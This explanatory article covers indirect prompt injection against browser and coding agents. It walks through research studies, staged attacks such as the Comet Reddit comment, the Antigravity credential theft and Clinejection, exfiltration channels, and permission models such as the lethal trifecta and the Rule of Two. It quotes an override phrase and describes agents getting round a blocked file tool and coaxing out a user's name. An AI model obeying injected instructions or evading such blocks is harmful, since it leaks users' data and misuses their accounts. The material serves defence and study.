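# Hijacking of AI agents through poisoned web pages: data theft, malware and misinformation

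## How a web page can take control of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out using a tool such as a web browser, email account or command line, and the model reads the result before choosing again. People use agents to compare products, sort mail and write software. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, so an attacker can place instructions in a web page, product review or email in the hope that the model will follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. When it works, the agent uses the access its user gave it to carry out the attacker's instructions. It may send private files to the attacker, run a malicious program, spend the user's money or give the user a false answer.

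The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, and nobody has found a general fix since. Writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) called indirect prompt injection "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

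The most relevant kinds of agent here are browser agents and coding agents. A browser agent reads and operates web pages, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to mail, shops and banks. A coding agent reads and edits files and can run commands on a computer. It also reads web pages, for instance to look up documentation.

### One turn of the loop

*Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reduces the typical web agent to four repeated steps: observe the page, have the model choose an action, execute the action, and add both the observation and the action to a running history. In the paper's example, a user asks a browser agent to put the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 into a shopping cart.

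The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the input the model has when it chooses its next step. At the start, this consists of the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model responds with an action, such as opening the shop's search page. The software fetches the page and adds it to the context as underlying code, a simplified outline of the kind that screen readers use, or a screenshot. The model then chooses its next action based on everything in the context. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests agents on replicas of six sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. Each observation given to the agent includes the user's task, the chat history, the addresses of all open pages, the tab in focus, the current address and a view of the page.

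A shop page combines the seller's listing, customers' reviews, advertisements and the platform's recommendations. Suppose a seller of $2,000 headphones posts a review that contains an instruction to disregard the budget and buy that pair. The review enters the model's context in the same way as the honest reviews, immediately before the model makes its choice. The seller has not broken into the shop or the user's computer, and the user may never see the text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that about 70% of the collected injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. Because the software keeps a history, the instruction can remain in the context for later steps.

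### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

Older systems also mixed commands with data. Telephone switches once took their control signals over the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. This ended only when AT&T redesigned the system in the 1980s to carry commands on a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). SQL injection exploits the same weakness when an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data such as a surname.

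Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values to the database separately, so that the database never executes a value. Language models have no equivalent protection, because a model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued this in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that feeds each candidate's CV to a model for scoring. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, that data works as an instruction. David C therefore prefers to compare prompt injection to the older "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without privileges gets a program that has them to use them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable"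 and thinks a complete fix may never come.

Developers wrap each part of the text a model reads in tags that label its role: the developer's system instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, its answers, and the output of tools. They then train the model to give system text priority over user text, and user text priority over tool output. A web page arrives as tool output, so the model should use it as information and never follow instructions in it.

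Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this fails because the model infers who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds and gives little weight to the tag. To measure this, they wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags of each role and trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same in every case, the classifier could learn only how the tags affect that activity. They then ran it on real conversations to estimate, for each piece of text, the probability that the model represents it as the user's, which they call "Userness".

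In the four open models tested, messages written in a user's style but tagged as tool output scored between 76% and 88% for the user role and never above 20% for the tool role. If the models relied on the tags, the user score should have been near zero. This suggests that a command in a web page influences an agent because it sounds like something a user would write.

The researchers then tested whether Userness predicts an agent's behaviour. They wrote 212 framings around one command to send out a private file, placed them in randomly chosen web pages, and had an agent summarise the pages. Some framings only claimed that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when Userness was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest.

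Those figures alone would not establish a cause. A framing that claims the user's authority might separately raise the classifier's reading and the model's compliance. Ye and colleagues report that Userness still predicted success when they controlled for the role each framing claimed, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the attacker's text imitated the model's own reasoning. In a chat test, such imitations succeeded 61% of the time. Rephrasing the same arguments so that they no longer sounded like the model's reasoning cut success to 10%.

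The disguise worked on agents too. Plain injections of the file-stealing command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts against every model but the smallest open one (26%), while injections with imitated reasoning succeeded in 56–70%. Ye and colleagues think the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks, and that a new disguise still works because the underlying confusion remains. The results fit that explanation, but they measured internal activity only in models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

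The study also qualifies David C's flat claim that a model draws no distinction between instructions and data. The models tested did represent quite sharply who was speaking, but they relied on cues that an attacker can forge, so for security the distinction is little better than none.

### The first demonstrations

Before 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves documents, anyone who can write one of those documents can give the model instructions. They tested this on three targets. The first was a set of chat applications they built on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, reading pages, handling email, consulting an address book and storing notes, all of which returned only prepared content. The second was Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 search chatbot, which could read whatever page the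 user had open in the Edge browser. For this test, the researchers hid their instructions in comments in web files on their own machine. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

In one Bing Chat session, the injected text instructed the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. A researcher playing the user asked about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about plans for the day and about work. When it learned that the user was a journalist, it asked whether the user wrote under a pen name. Once it had the real name, it produced a link with a scrambled version of the name in the address, described the site as an exclusive community, and urged the user to click. Clicking would have sent the name to whoever ran the site.

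The paper sorts the possible harms into six threats, and its authors demonstrated at least one attack for each.

| Threat | What the researchers got the system to do | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Coax out the user's name and put it in a link | Bing Chat and their own application |
| Fraud | Announce a fake gift-card prize that required the user to "verify" an account | Bing Chat |
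| Malware | Recommend malicious links; forward the injection by email to the user's contacts | Bing Chat; their own application |
| Intrusion | Fetch new orders from the attacker's server; save the injection in memory and reload it in a later session; skew code suggestions | Their own application; Copilot |
| Manipulated content | Give wrong summaries, suppress *The New York Times* as a source, deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
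| Availability | Stall on pointless background work, or garble its own search queries | Bing Chat |

This was evidence that the attacks were possible, but not of how often they would work. Greshake and colleagues planted nothing on the public web and reported no success rates, though they say their injections often worked as first written. The Copilot attack was much less effective in larger programs. The researchers had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, where a hijacked model could have reached more. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft but describe no fix for the general weakness, and they compare patching individual tricks to whack-a-mole. The models they tested are long out of date, but their list of threats has aged better because it depends far more on what an application can do than on which model it uses.

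### What counts as hijacking

The literature uses the terms "agent hijacking" and "indirect prompt injection" loosely. NIST's *Technical Blog*, a 2025 post by the AI centre of the US standards agency, defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection in which malicious instructions in data cause an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. A later post from the same centre, NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, treats the two terms as synonyms. Khodayari and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as an attack that induces a model to follow embedded instructions, but they count instructions on web pages whether or not a model followed them.

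Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else. Hijacking is an injection that succeeds, so that the agent pursues the attacker's aim instead of the user's. Using separate terms for the attempt and the success makes it harder to mistake a count of hostile pages for a count of victims.

NIST's evaluations give an agent a legitimate task from the user and plant a second, malicious task in the data it reads. The agent counts as hijacked only if it completes the malicious task, not if it merely starts it. It may also finish the user's task, which a competent attacker would prefer because a user who gets the expected result has less reason to look further. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites a benchmark in which simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios,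 but agents completed the attacker's goal far less often.

Several other failures resemble hijacking from the outside.

In a jailbreak, users try to talk the model out of its safety rules. The agent is still taking orders from the user it serves, so nobody has hijacked it. The wording can be identical to that of an injection, and Franklin and colleagues describe jailbreak text that attackers embed in web pages for agents to find. The two cases differ in who wrote the text and whom the agent was working for.

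An injection leaves the model unchanged, so an agent restarted on a clean page, with nothing carried over in its memory, behaves normally. Poisoned training data, by contrast, changes the model itself before anyone uses it, and the fault is present wherever the model is used.

A malicious browser extension already runs in the user's browser. It can read or alter pages with its own permissions, so it does not need a language model to follow instructions. If it inserts text into a page to steer an agent, that is also a hijacking, with the extension as the means of delivery.

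Agents also misbehave without an attacker. Shortly after its launch, Bing Chat produced hostile and unsettling replies that, as Greshake and colleagues note, no adversary had prompted. Such failures are easy to confuse with hijackings after an incident, because the logs contain a harmful action in either case. An investigator has to find the planted instruction before calling the incident a hijacking.

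### Taking over the action, or altering only the result

Piet and colleagues distinguish two goals an attacker can achieve. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker makes the agent do things outside the user's task, such as signing in to the user's bank and wiring money. In outcome manipulation, the agent still carries out the user's task, but the attacker changes the result. In their example, a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, and a rival seller's injection leads the agent to buy a copy from a less reputable maker.

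They compare both attacks to attacks on ordinary programs. Control-flow hijacking is like running code the attacker chose, because it creates steps that nobody planned. Outcome manipulation is like tampering with a value inside a program, which can send the program down a different branch but cannot add a new one. In the 2023 demonstrations, the application that fetched instructions from the attacker's server had lost control of its actions, while the chatbot that denied Einstein's Nobel Prize was still answering the user's question but gave a wrong answer.

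Both count as hijacking under the definition above if an injected instruction caused them, but they call for different precautions. An agent that summarises product reviews does not need to add anything to a cart, so its designer can block that action in advance. False sentences in the summary are harder to block, because the agent has to write sentences to do its task. An altered result is also harder to notice, since a slanted recommendation looks like any other recommendation, whereas an unexplained bank transfer appears on a statement.

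### Cases at the edge of the definition

Piet and colleagues exclude false pages that would also fool a person. They count a review that instructs the model to ignore the budget, but not a batch of fake praise for the second-best headphones, because the praise could mislead a human shopper just as well. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) tested this kind of fabrication by giving agents search results that contained invented scientific papers. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 accepted the fake papers about 95% of the time and cited them as authoritative, while Claude 3.5 often remarked that the paper it expected to find was missing and relied on what it already knew. All three are old models. The agents were deceived rather than hijacked, because they had received no instruction from the attacker and were still trying to do what the user wanted.

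Whether a person would also have been fooled does not settle every case, because attackers can disguise a command as a helpful step in the task, such as a download supposedly required to see the results. A hurried person might comply too. It seems better to ask what the agent did with the text. An agent that believed a false statement and acted on it for the user's sake was deceived, while one that adopted a stranger's instruction and served the stranger's purpose was hijacked, even if many people would have done the same. Some notices will still be borderline, since "this download is required" is both a claim and an instruction.

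Some sites post notices telling AI systems not to copy their text. Site owners have long stated such wishes in robots.txt, a small file addressed to automated visitors, but agents do not consistently respect it. Some owners have moved the message into the page itself. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of these protective directives, many of them worded like attacks. One recurring template combines an order to disregard all previous instructions with a statement that AI systems have no permission to use the content. They count these directives as injections, but NIST presumably would not, because its definition requires malicious instructions and harmful actions.

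Whether such a notice hijacks an agent depends on what the agent does after reading it. An agent that tells the user the site forbids copying and then stops has treated the text as information about the site's terms. An agent that abandons the task and produces random numbers, as the most common template in the study asks, has followed someone else's instruction against its user. That is a hijacking even if the owner has a fair complaint about AI companies. The owner's motive affects how much blame they deserve, but the user is left without an answer either way. Such notices also weaken the assumption in Piet and colleagues' threat model that website owners are trusted parties with little reason to attack their visitors. In the large web archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, about four in five injections came from the site's own operator.

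Wording alone does not show whether a piece of text is an attack. When Google scanned web pages for injections, many of the hits were research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted attacks to explain them. An agent that obeyed one of those quotations would be following an instruction that nobody meant for it.

A page can also cause harm without containing any instructions, so a filter that looks for commands won't detect it. Franklin and colleagues describe how an attacker can fill a source text with authoritative-sounding phrases so that a model asked to summarize it repeats its slant. They also cite an experiment in which shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading anxiety-inducing stories.

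A site can also show the agent a different page from the one its user would see. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured this by requesting the same pages both as an ordinary browser and as a visitor that identified itself as ChatGPT's page fetcher. On the 10,000 most popular sites, the self-identified agent got the same page 74% of the time, an altered page 5% of the time and a refusal 21% of the time. Text written only for agents was rare. Refusals changed what agents told their users on most of the affected pages. Cloaking also weakens the comparison with a deceived person, because that comparison depends on the person being able to look at the same page, and here the user sees only the agent's answer. Cloaking is hijacking only if the altered page carries an instruction and the agent follows it.

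*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin and colleagues, uses the term "trap" for much of this wider range of attacks. A trap is content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit an agent. The paper sorts traps by what they target. Content injection targets the agent's perception, semantic manipulation its reasoning, cognitive state traps its memory and learning, and behavioural control its actions. Systemic traps exploit the way many agents react to one another, and human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to mislead the person supervising it. The slanted summary above is semantic manipulation, which the paper describes as working without overt commands. The categories are not strict, though, because the paper also counts malicious instructions that pose as a security exercise as semantic manipulation, and those are injections by any definition.

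A trap must also be designed with agents in mind, so a fraudulent shop built to cheat people is neither a trap nor an injection, even if an agent buys from it. The evidence for the six classes is uneven. Franklin wrote on X that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. The paper is more cautious, describing content injection and behavioural control as the better understood threats, and systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as a more theoretical danger expected to emerge as agents multiply.

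## Which permissions make which harms possible

How much an attacker can achieve through an injection depends on the agent's permissions, meaning everything the agent can actually read, send, change, run, publish or remember. For example, an agent without access to a user's mailbox cannot leak the mail in it, even if it follows the attacker's instructions exactly.

Some attackers clearly write with particular permissions in mind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten injections that Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint found in live web content. One orders the deletion of files and directories, which only an agent with a command line could carry out. Another gives a PayPal link and the steps for paying $5,000, and could work only on an agent that can make payments. A third asks the agent to credit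 a named consultant with the page's content and recommend hiring him, for which the agent only needs to be able to answer its user.

David C advises designers to assume that an injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This assumption sets an upper limit on the damage. Sorting an agent's permissions by what they contribute to an attack helps to work out that limit.

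### Five kinds of permission

*Reading private data* covers files, email and pages behind a login. It also covers private material already in the agent's context, such as a card number from a page it visited earlier.

*Sending information out* covers every outbound channel, and an agent has more of these than its list of tools suggests. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", points out that any web request can leak data, because the agent can write the stolen data into the address it requests. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, also counts loading an image and showing the user a link to click as outbound channels.

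Permission to *change or run things* ranges from altering an account setting or buying something to editing files and executing commands. Permission to run programs is the most powerful of this kind, because a program can read, send and change whatever the machine allows it to.

*Reaching an audience* means showing text to people who may believe it, whether one user or a million followers. Nearly every useful agent has this permission, because it has to report back to someone.

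*Writing to memory* means storing text that the agent will load into its context in a later session.

One action can use several permissions at once. Posting a public comment, for example, both sends information out and reaches an audience. The possible harm depends on what an agent can do, which does not always match what its designer meant to permit. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of browser agents, notes that an agent cannot open the browser's password store but can log in by having the browser fill in the passwords. It also describes agents acting through sessions the user has left open. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised.

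### The condition for a harm

Each harm has one or more minimal sets of permissions. A set is minimal if it is enough to cause the harm and no smaller part of it would be. Let *P* be the permissions an agent holds, and let *M(h)* be the collection of minimal sets for a harm *h*. Then:

A harm *h* is reachable if and only if attacker text enters the agent's context and the agent's permissions *P* include every permission in at least one set *S* in *M(h)*.

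"Reachable" means possible. The model may still ignore the injection, and how often it does so is a separate question.

The minimal sets for data theft are {read, send} and, if the agent can change who has access, {change}. For example, an agent can approve the attacker's app on the user's account, and the app can then fetch private data without the agent reading or sending any. Code execution on the agent's own machine needs {change}, specifically the ability to run or install a program. A hijacked assistant can also recommend a malicious download, which needs only {audience} and a user who trusts the recommendation. Spending money and deleting data need {change}. Spreading falsehoods needs {audience}, as does sending messages in the user's name, where the audience is the user's contacts. A hijacking that outlasts the session needs {memory}, and any further harm in the later session also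 needs the permissions for that harm.

Of the six threats Greshake and colleagues listed in 2023, only loss of availability requires no permissions, since any hijacked agent can fail to do its job.

Adding a permission can therefore make a harm possible but never prevents one. To rule out a harm, a designer must remove at least one permission from every minimal set that allows it. For example, taking away an agent's outbound channels stops it from emailing the user's files, but the agent can still expose them if it can approve access requests.

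The table applies the condition to five agents, assuming that attacker text has reached each agent's context. The permissions in the first column are illustrative, and real products vary.

| Agent and assumed permissions | Data theft | Code execution | Misuse of accounts | Falsehoods | Lasting hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page summariser: answers one user in plain text, without live links or images | No | Only if the user runs what it recommends | No | Yes, to one reader | No |
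| Logged-in browser agent: reads and operates sites where the user is signed in | Yes, by sending data or granting access | Only with a route to local files or a command line, or a user's help | Yes: purchases, settings, messages | Yes, to the user and readers of its posts | Only if it keeps a memory |
| Email assistant: reads, sends and deletes mail | Yes, by sending data | Only if someone runs what it sends or recommends | Yes: phishing, deleted mail | Yes, to the user and contacts | Only if it later rereads mail it wrote |
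| Coding agent: edits files, runs commands, has open network access | Yes | Yes | Yes, wherever it finds credentials | Yes, in its reports and its code | Yes, through files it reloads |
| Posting agent: reads the web and posts from one public account, with no private data | No | Only if a reader runs what it recommends | Yes: posts in the owner's name | Yes, to every follower | Only if it rereads its own posts |

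Every agent in the table can spread falsehoods. The posting agent has no private data to leak, but it can mislead more people than the other four. Some entries depend on how the agent is installed. According to *Mind the Web*, a browser agent that runs as an extension needs the user's explicit permission to open local files, while agents that launch their own browser on the user's machine typically have file access from the start.

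The five kinds of permission are broad. An agent that can read a shopping list and one that can read a payroll both have permission to read private data, so an assessment has to name the particular files, channels and accounts each agent can use.

### The confused deputy

David C's comparison with a confused deputy goes back to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler there that staff had allowed to write files in a system directory so that it could collect usage statistics. Anyone running the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

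Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the staff who installed it and the user who ran it. When it opened a file, it could not specify which authority it was using. He did not blame the code, which had been correct when written. His solution was a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user without rights to the billing file would have had no token to pass to the compiler, and knowing the file's name would have been useless.

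A browser agent is in a similar position. The user's login sessions give it authority, and instructions on the page it is reading can direct how it uses that authority. Hossen (2026) tested this in *The Agent Clicks Approve* with agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that an access review was blocking the work and linked to the review. The agent followed the link, pressed "Approve access" for an outside app, and reported the approval to the user as progress. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup tasks, and the page supplied the outside address that would receive the account's billing events.

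Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs across both scenarios. When a harmless note replaced the attacker's, the agent sent no such request in any of 92 runs. The attacker's note never told the agent to disregard its task, so it read like an ordinary step in a workflow. When Hossen told Haiku that only the user's task could authorise an approval, 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded.

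The test pages ran on Hossen's own server, required no login or second confirmation, and issued no working access token. The figures therefore don't show how often the attack would succeed against a real service with stricter checks. But they do support the confused-deputy diagnosis, because the service received a genuine form from a genuine session, and nothing in the request showed that the user had never chosen the app.

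David C quotes a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's note could then do no more on the user's account than the stranger could.

### How a browser agent gets around the same-origin policy

Browsers normally prevent websites from reading one another, even when a user has several open, by enforcing the same-origin policy. An origin consists of a page's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number, so the http and https versions of the same address have different origins. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), gives the formal rule that a script on page *k* may access data from page *s* only if *o(k)* = *o(s)*, where *o(w)* is the origin of page *w*. The policy applies to scripts, so people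 can still copy text from their bank's site and paste it into a forum.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts from reading data across sites, but it doesn't stop a user from reading one site and typing what they read into another. A browser agent can do the same. It reads a bank page, keeps the contents in its history, then opens a forum and types them there. The browser doesn't block this because no script has crossed the boundary between the sites.

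In August 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, published an attack on Perplexity's Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, its agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, triggered a one-time password, read the password in the user's open Gmail session, and posted both as a reply on Reddit. The address and password were enough to take over the Perplexity account. Perplexity issued a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. Brave later judged the flaw patched, then found after publication that it still wasn't fully fixed.

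Some products give their agents less access than this. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner compared seven browsers with built-in agents for their paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They carried out a complete cross-site data theft on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, and found the preconditions for one in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access and kept stronger separation. They conclude that in the more permissive products, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked an end-to-end injection attack.

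Wang and colleagues measured that resistance. In their tests, an agent handled private information on one site and then visited a second site containing an injection. Atlas, a current commercial browser, wrote the exact private data into an imitation Google Form in 29 of 30 runs and into an imitation GitHub page in 12 of 30. The attacker controlled the whole form but could only post on the GitHub page, which may explain part of the gap. The pages were synthetic and the runs few, so the precise rates matter less than the frequent failures on both pages.

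Data can also leak between pages without an attacker. When one page displayed another inside a frame and the user asked for a written summary of everything visible, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the framed page's private data into the outer page every time. Wang and colleagues saw no such leaks when the agent visited clean pages one after another.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, is the best-known rule about which permissions are dangerous together. Under this rule, an attacker can steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. In the notation above, this is {read, send} plus the condition that attacker text reaches the agent.

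To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have private data worth stealing, to read untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and to be able to send the data out. Past fixes support the last requirement in particular. Willison lists 17 products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which researchers had shown this kind of theft, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel.

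Users can easily assemble this combination of permissions, because the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages them to mix tools from different suppliers. Even a single tool may be enough. GitHub's official tool could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code repositories, and publish changes where an attacker could see them.

The trifecta makes theft possible, but whether an attempt succeeds still depends on the model and, as Ye and colleagues found, on the wording. Some later writers overstate the rule. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a filter against the combination, describes an agent with the trifecta as "unconditionally exploitable".

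A more serious limitation is that the trifecta describes only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. An agent that reads hostile pages can still send spam without access to private data, and can still delete the user's files or misreport their contents without external communication. An analysis by Microsoft broadens the third condition to cover acting on external services as well as communicating with them. *ASTELD* (2026) applies that version to OpenClaw, an agent with full system privileges on its user's device, and derives further harms from it, including installing software and rewriting the agent's memory files so that the attack survives a restart. Those harms are real, but they come from {change} and {memory} and don't depend on access to private data.

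Even for theft, the rule has to be interpreted broadly. Hossen's agents clicked to give an outsider access to an account, without reading the account's data or sending it anywhere. That click could count as external communication, but a designer checking for email tools and web requests would probably miss it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) recommends limiting an agent to two of three abilities in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. This limit applies until injections can be reliably detected and refused. An agent that needs all three abilities should work only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

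Adding "change state" to [C] brings in purchases, deletions and commands, which the trifecta leaves out. Willison welcomed the rule for this reason.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that can read spam, search the inbox and send mail. Instructions injected through a spam message could make the assistant collect private mail and forward it to an attacker. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents that attack, but each resulting design leaves different risks.

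If the assistant loses [A], it processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. By the condition for harm, an injection can then achieve nothing as long as no attacker text gets in. This is hard to guarantee, since a friend can forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account.

If the assistant loses [C], it can read everything but can write only to trusted recipients, or must wait for the user to check each draft. This stops the theft as long as the user reads the drafts, but Meta mentions the danger of users blindly confirming warnings. The assistant can still misreport what a letter from the bank says. Meta places misinformation outside the rule, as a "lower consequence" outcome. That ranking seems right when the assistant misreports a newsletter, but less so when it misreports a payment deadline or a medical result.

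Without [B], an assistant still reads strangers' text and acts on it, but it can't reach sensitive data or systems. Meta says that an injection would then have no meaningful impact. The posting agent in the table is a hard case for this claim because a hijacker could use it to publish a false product recall to every follower, even though it has no private data. The rule covers this agent only if its designer counts the public account as a sensitive system. The rule then holds up, but applying it depends mostly on deciding what is sensitive.

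The rule counts properties per session, so it can miss attacks that pass through an agent's memory. Suppose an agent browses the open web on Monday, without access to anything private, and saves a note that contains an attacker's text. On Tuesday it loads the note while handling company files, with no web access. Neither session appears to have all three properties, yet the attacker's text is now in a session with access to the files. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks of this kind, in which a document corrupts an agent's memory and changes its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. To prevent this, a designer has to treat anything written in an exposed session as untrusted input to later ones.

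Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. The agent can start with web access and no private data, then make a one-way switch that gives it access to internal systems and disables communication. Attacker text may still be in the context after the switch, but the attacker no longer has a way to get data out.

### Permissions that combine into new ones

Both rules assume that somebody can list what an agent is able to do. This is hard because other programs act on what the agent writes. Suppose an agent may edit files in one folder but has no permission to run anything. If a scheduled program runs a script from that folder every night, the agent can in effect run code with that program's rights by editing the script. As Chu writes, harm can arise from a combination of authorised actions rather than from any one of them.

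So *P* in the condition for harm has to include more than the permissions the agent was granted. One can build it by starting with those permissions, adding the permissions of any program that will execute or follow something the agent can write, and repeating until nothing new appears.

In December 2025, the maintainers of the coding tool Cline set up an agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with an account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. The maintainers did not give the agent the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, which limited the damage an injection could do directly (Willison, 2026). But the sorting job shared a cache of program files with a job that published a test version every night, and that job did have the credentials.

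adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, a security researcher's account of the flaw, describes the chain. An injected bug report gets the agent to run the attacker's code. That code replaces files in the shared cache. The nightly job loads them, and the attacker's code now runs next to the publishing credentials and can steal them. The credentials for test versions also worked for the releases that went to ordinary users. An agent whose job was to label bug reports could thus open the way to publishing software to millions of developers. The researcher confirmed the injection step in a copy of the repository, and did not run the rest of the chain against Cline.

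The researcher reported the flaw on January 1, 2026 and got no substantive reply before publishing on February 9. Cline removed the sorting job that day, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache, and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong publishing token. On February 17 someone used the token that was still active to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), this version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, on users' machines. How the intruder got the token remains unproven. The researcher found signs that someone had tampered with the cache in late January and early February, and considers the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in.

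## Stealing data

Data exfiltration means moving private data to a place where the attacker can read it. Once the attacker's text has reached an agent, theft still requires the other two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, which are access to the data and a way to send it out. Researchers staged all the thefts described below, and injections written to steal data appear to be rare on the public web so far.

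### From a web guide to stored credentials

Antigravity is a code editor from Google in which Gemini agents write and run software. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, published by the security company PromptArmor in November 2025, describes a theft that meets both conditions.

In the demonstration, a developer wants to connect an application to an Oracle product and gives the agent the address of an integration guide found online. The guide contains an injection in one-point type halfway down. The injected text includes a description of a fictitious tool that will supposedly help the developer understand the integration, and a request that the agent send the tool some code and credentials.

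The agent first tries to open the file containing the credentials with its file-reading tool, but Antigravity's default settings block this. It then prints the file with a terminal command. This works because Google restricted only the file-reading tool, so the agent still had permission to read the file through the terminal.

To send the credentials and code out, the agent writes them into a web address and instructs a second agent, which operates a browser, to open it. Antigravity checks such addresses against a list of permitted sites, but Google's default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. The attacker uses such an address to read the credentials.

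PromptArmor used the settings that Antigravity recommends at installation, which let the agent decide when to ask for human review. The attack required the browser tools to be on, but PromptArmor found three other leaks that did not. A developer watching the agent might have stopped the attack, though Antigravity encourages people to leave several agents working in the background. PromptArmor did not report the flaw to Google privately, because Google already warns new users about data theft, and PromptArmor describes no fix. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported similar flaws in May 2025 to the makers of Windsurf, the editor on which Google based Antigravity. According to *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, those flaws were still there when Google released its version.

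### The ways out

Several methods of stealing data from an agent put the private data in a web address, which the site receiving the request can log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background.

A *link shown to the user* is the slowest method, since no data leaves until somebody clicks. Greshake and colleagues' attack on Bing Chat ended with such a link. Some chat apps, including Telegram and Slack, remove the need for a click by fetching a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor points out that the preview sends the same kind of request as a click, so an agent that answers through such an app can leak data as soon as it replies.

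Many chat programs let a model include an image in its answer by giving the image's address, which the user's browser then requests immediately, without a click. Rehberger reported this way of stealing data to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from loading images from arbitrary sites that May. OpenAI added a partial check in December 2023 and a stronger one around August 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Researchers have since found the same flaw in dozens of products. EchoLeak, an attack delivered by email, also used it, according to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*.

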